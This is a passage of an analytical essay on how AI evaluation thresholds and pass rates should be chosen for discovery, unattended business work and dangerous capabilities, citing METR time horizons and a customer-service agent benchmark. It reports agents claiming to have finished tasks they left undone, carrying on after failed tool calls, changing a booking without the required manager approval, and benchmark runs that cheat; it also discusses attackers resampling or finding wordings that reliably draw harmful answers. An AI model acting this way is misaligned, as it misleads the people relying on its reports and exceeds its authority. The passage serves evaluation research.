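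Marcus put more weight on reliability. In 2023, he argued that GPT-4 had the same kinds of strengths and weaknesses as earlier models, and that hallucination, reliability and complex planning were all still unsolved problems. In his forecasts for 2026, he wrote that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and doubted that many people would still disagree in public.

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports on a debate between Bubeck and Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models in 2021. They debated whether chatbots really understand or only simulate understanding through data and calculations. A higher pass rate can't settle that question by itself, because both sides can accept the same score and explain it differently.

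Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, still holds that a language model "gives something that sounds like an answer" rather than answering the question. He grants that programming assistants have made real progress, which he attributes to specialisation and to the controls that companies build around the models. Computer-checked proofs are a difficult case for this view, because a proof assistant accepts only steps that follow, so a proof that merely sounds right will fail. Brooks could reply that the proof assistant is one of these controls, since it filters out the model's bad attempts. But the model still has to produce a correct proof before the proof assistant can select it.

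## How high a pass rate each use requires

How often a model has to succeed depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only some computing time if something catches the mistake. A wrong refund costs a company money, and the company may not find out until a customer complains.

### Discovery with a checker

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of AI-generated results with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. One result is a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence was a central open question in group theory.

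Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement says what the open problem asks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. This is much less work than checking the proofs, since it means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The check matters because a correct proof can establish less than people think. For example, OpenAI's later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also has a Lean version, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof is narrower than the announcement suggested.

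When a model is used for discovery, the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the result is true. A proof that Lean accepts is just as valid after 999 failures, whereas a unicorn drawing is weak evidence of ability if the researchers discarded 999 others. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and studied its success rate on this one only after verifying the first proof (OpenAI, 2026).

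The pass rate does affect the price. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a verified success is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

At a success rate of 1% and $10 an attempt, a success takes 100 attempts on average and costs $1,000, plus the cost of checking. The actual cost depends heavily on luck, with a 37% chance of no success in the first $1,000 of attempts and a 5% chance of none in the first $3,000. For an open problem, nobody knows the success rate beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the next success will cost $500 or $5 million.

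If checking is free and reliable, an attempt is worth making whenever the pass rate times the value of a success exceeds the cost of the attempt. For a result worth $100,000, a $10 attempt is worthwhile at any pass rate above one in 10,000.

The calculation changes when checking is slow. Outside mathematicians had to read the May proof, and if an expert charges $500 to read each attempt, the reading costs far more than running the model.

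| How the attempts are checked (p = 1%, $10 an attempt) | Average cost of a verified success |
|---|---|
| Free automatic checker | $1,000 |
| Expert reads every attempt for $500 | $51,000 |
| Free screen rejects 95% of wrong attempts, and the expert reads the rest | About $4,000 |

The last row assumes that the screen never rejects a correct proof. If it rejected half of the correct proofs, the cost would double.

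A fallible checker causes a different problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of them are. So the checker's rate of wrong acceptances has to be well below the model's success rate. Lean is reliable enough for a model that rarely succeeds, but many test suites are not. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of gaps in its tests, bad formatting or poor general quality.

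### Work that nobody checks

A traveller asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses this example to explain why its test, ThinkingBox, ignores what an agent claims to have done. The test gives the agent a set of invented business records, tools for changing them and a simulated customer who answers questions. At the end, it compares the records with the state they should be in. The agent may reach that state in any way, but it fails if it makes a wrong change, leaves one out or adds an extra one. A few tasks also require the reply to include specific information, such as a warning that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

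*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 such tasks, in fields including retail, car insurance and staff IT support. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Cost per successful run | Total cost per task passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.48 | $13.30 |
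| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | $0.24 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | $0.18 | $24.36 |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but it passed nearly twice as many tasks on every run. On the tasks that each model failed at least once, Astra succeeded in about 23% of runs and GPT-5.4 in about 54%. Astra's failures cluster in particular tasks, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. A company that can't check the work should therefore prefer Astra and use it only for the tasks it always passes. Someone who can check the work and has time for retries might do better with GPT-5.4, which solved 91% of the tasks at least once.

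Li and colleagues calculated the price of dependable work in the last column by dividing the cost of all 10,140 runs by the number of tasks that the model passed every time. This is the cost of finding a dependable task by trying every task 20 times, and a single run costs much less (about 32 cents for Claude Opus 5). Even so, the cheapest model per success may not be the cheapest source of dependable work. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly cheaper per success than GPT-5.4 but costs over 40% more per dependable task. The most extreme case is o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, which cost an estimated $36,803 to run and passed four tasks every time. These figures are estimates from list prices and exclude the cost of any damage that a failure would cause.

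For unattended work, the pass rate a company needs depends largely on the damage a failure does. Suppose each success saves v dollars of staff time and each failure costs c dollars to fix. Ignoring the price of the run, the agent is worth using only if its pass rate p is greater than c/(c + v). If a success saves $5 and a failure costs $95, the threshold is 95%. If a failure costs $495, it is 99%. As failures become more expensive, the threshold approaches 100%, the requirement that every attempt succeed.

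Twenty perfect runs don't show that a model meets either threshold, because its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. A company that needs a 99% pass rate would have to see about 300 runs without a failure.

Retrying can't make up the difference in real use, because the results can't be graded the way the test grades them. ThinkingBox compares the records with a correct result that someone wrote down in advance, and nobody has done this for a live customer's request. Many of the failed runs also looked finished. In about 80% of failures, on average across models, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and it sometimes carried on as though the step had worked.

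Training can improve a model's dependability much more than its average pass rate. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a request to change a $1,450 hotel booking, for which company policy required a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. Across the benchmark, its pass@1 rose by nine points, to 60.8%, while the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107.

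A language model also plays the customer, and its replies can differ from run to run, so some of the variation in results may not come from the agent. But real customers vary too, so a company would have to cope with this anyway.

### Rare successes at dangerous tasks

A success rate too low to be useful to a business may still be alarming if the capability is dangerous. Suppose a model gives a response that causes serious harm to one query in 100,000. Over a million independent queries, the expected number of such responses is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or 99.995%.

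Direct testing can hardly detect rates this low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 attempts without a single harmful response. METR uses far fewer runs to test how well agents work on their own, though it prioritises these tests when people will use them to assess risks from autonomous AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first adjusts the agent's tools and settings on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs each task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and reviewers look for runs that gained their score by cheating. METR reports the results at success rates of 50% and 80%. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can carry out long projects fairly dependably, but a model with a 1% chance of succeeding at a task would fail all six runs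 94% of the time.

An evaluator can estimate very low pass rates by splitting a task into stages and multiplying the pass rates for each stage. If a model passes three independent stages 2%, 2% and 2.5% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. A few hundred attempts at each stage would give a rough estimate of each rate. If success at one stage makes success at the others more likely, multiplying the rates gives too low an estimate for the whole task.

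An average rate can also hide whether anyone can get a dangerous response reliably. If a model gives one harmful response in 100,000 queries, every query might carry the same tiny risk, or one unusual wording might work every time for anyone who learns it. Sampling ordinary queries gives the same average in both cases, so evaluators also have to search for wordings that raise the rate.

One objection is that counting rare successes overstates the danger when an attacker can't recognise them. Suppose one in 100 of a model's answers to a harmful request would work. An attacker who collects 100 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one that works (the pass@100 score). But if he can't tell which one it is and can act on only one, his chance of success is still 1%, so the right measure is the ordinary success rate rather than pass@100.

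The strength of this objection depends on what the attacker knows and what he is trying to do. If he knows enough to reject nine in ten of the bad answers, his chance of picking a good one rises from 1% to about 9%. For some tasks, he can also tell whether an attempt worked. Someone who breaks into a computer system usually knows that he is in, so he can keep trying until something works, unless his failures expose him. The objection doesn't apply to accidents, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records by mistake, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone recognising a success.

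The right measure therefore depends on the threat. For misuse, it is at-least-once scoring if the attacker can easily test each answer, and the average rate otherwise. For accidents, it is the expected number of failures over everything the model will do.

### METR's time horizon

People who track progress want one number that they can compare across years, so they fix a success rate and measure how hard a task the model can do at that rate. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it would succeed half the time. The model itself may take more or less time.

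METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, one way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The predicted success rate at t = h is 50% whatever the value of b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that METR first put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts 89% success on ten-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones.

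The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks would also ruin the result, since even a perfect model would score only 98% if a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible.

Individual tasks at a model's 50% horizon can have success rates far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a checker and unlimited retries, it could have completed about two-thirds of these tasks, but it was dependable unattended only on the third where it always succeeded.

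The table gives METR's figures for four models released in early 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes |

METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with these tasks, and added longer and more open-ended ones in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

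The threshold affects which model appears to lead. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's time horizon at a 50% success rate but a shorter one at 80%. Both leads are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a range that includes Gemini's 50% horizon.

The reasons for using the 50% horizon as the headline figure are mostly statistical. Tests contain plenty of tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so an evaluator can estimate the 50% horizon without extremely short tasks or a nearly flawless test. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so either can be used to track the pace of progress.

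The case for requiring an 80% pass rate is that people care about what they can rely on. When METR published GPT-5's figures, a reader argued that its 25-minute horizon at 80% was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. On his reading, the scenario implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. He was right that this wouldn't happen by then, as the best model released by that date reached 55 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached more than three hours the following April, so the forecast seems to have been wrong by months rather than years.

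*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job one can hand to a model. But it doesn't favor 80% over 50%, because both sides of the comparison use 80%. The gap comes from the extrapolation and from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR itself says that agents do worse on messier work.

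*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR gave models new open-ended tasks in which they had to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. A time horizon therefore mainly measures performance on work that a checker can score, which is also the work at which reinforcement learning most easily improves models.

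Other choices in the analysis matter at least as much as the threshold. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

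Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for them than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Time horizons could therefore double at a steady rate even while the pace of real improvement changed.

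### Whether "can" depends on who is asking

Suppose an agent completes a task in 70% of attempts. A researcher who can check each result would say that the agent can do the task, while a company that wants to run it unsupervised would say that it can't. One could object that a capability belongs to the model and shouldn't depend on the evaluator's interests.

The success probability, however, doesn't change with those interests. Ice ten centimetres thick is safe for a skater but not for a lorry, though its thickness is the same for both. Similarly, p is a fact about the model under stated conditions, and "can" adds a threshold that depends on the use. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability leaves room for such a threshold, since it lets the required reliability vary from one capability to another.

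The evaluator's interests also affect the pass rate p, because she chooses the prompt, the temperature, the tools and the questions. But once she states those conditions, someone with opposite interests can repeat the test and should get about the same number. If she says only that the model "can" do something, nobody can check her claim this way.

One danger is that an evaluator may pick the threshold after seeing the results. A company could announce that its model can solve a famous problem because one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, and tell a regulator that the same model can't do something dangerous because 999 attempts in 1,000 failed. Both statements might be defensible, since there is a way to check each attempt in the first case and there may not be in the second. But the company should have to publish both success rates and explain why the thresholds differ.
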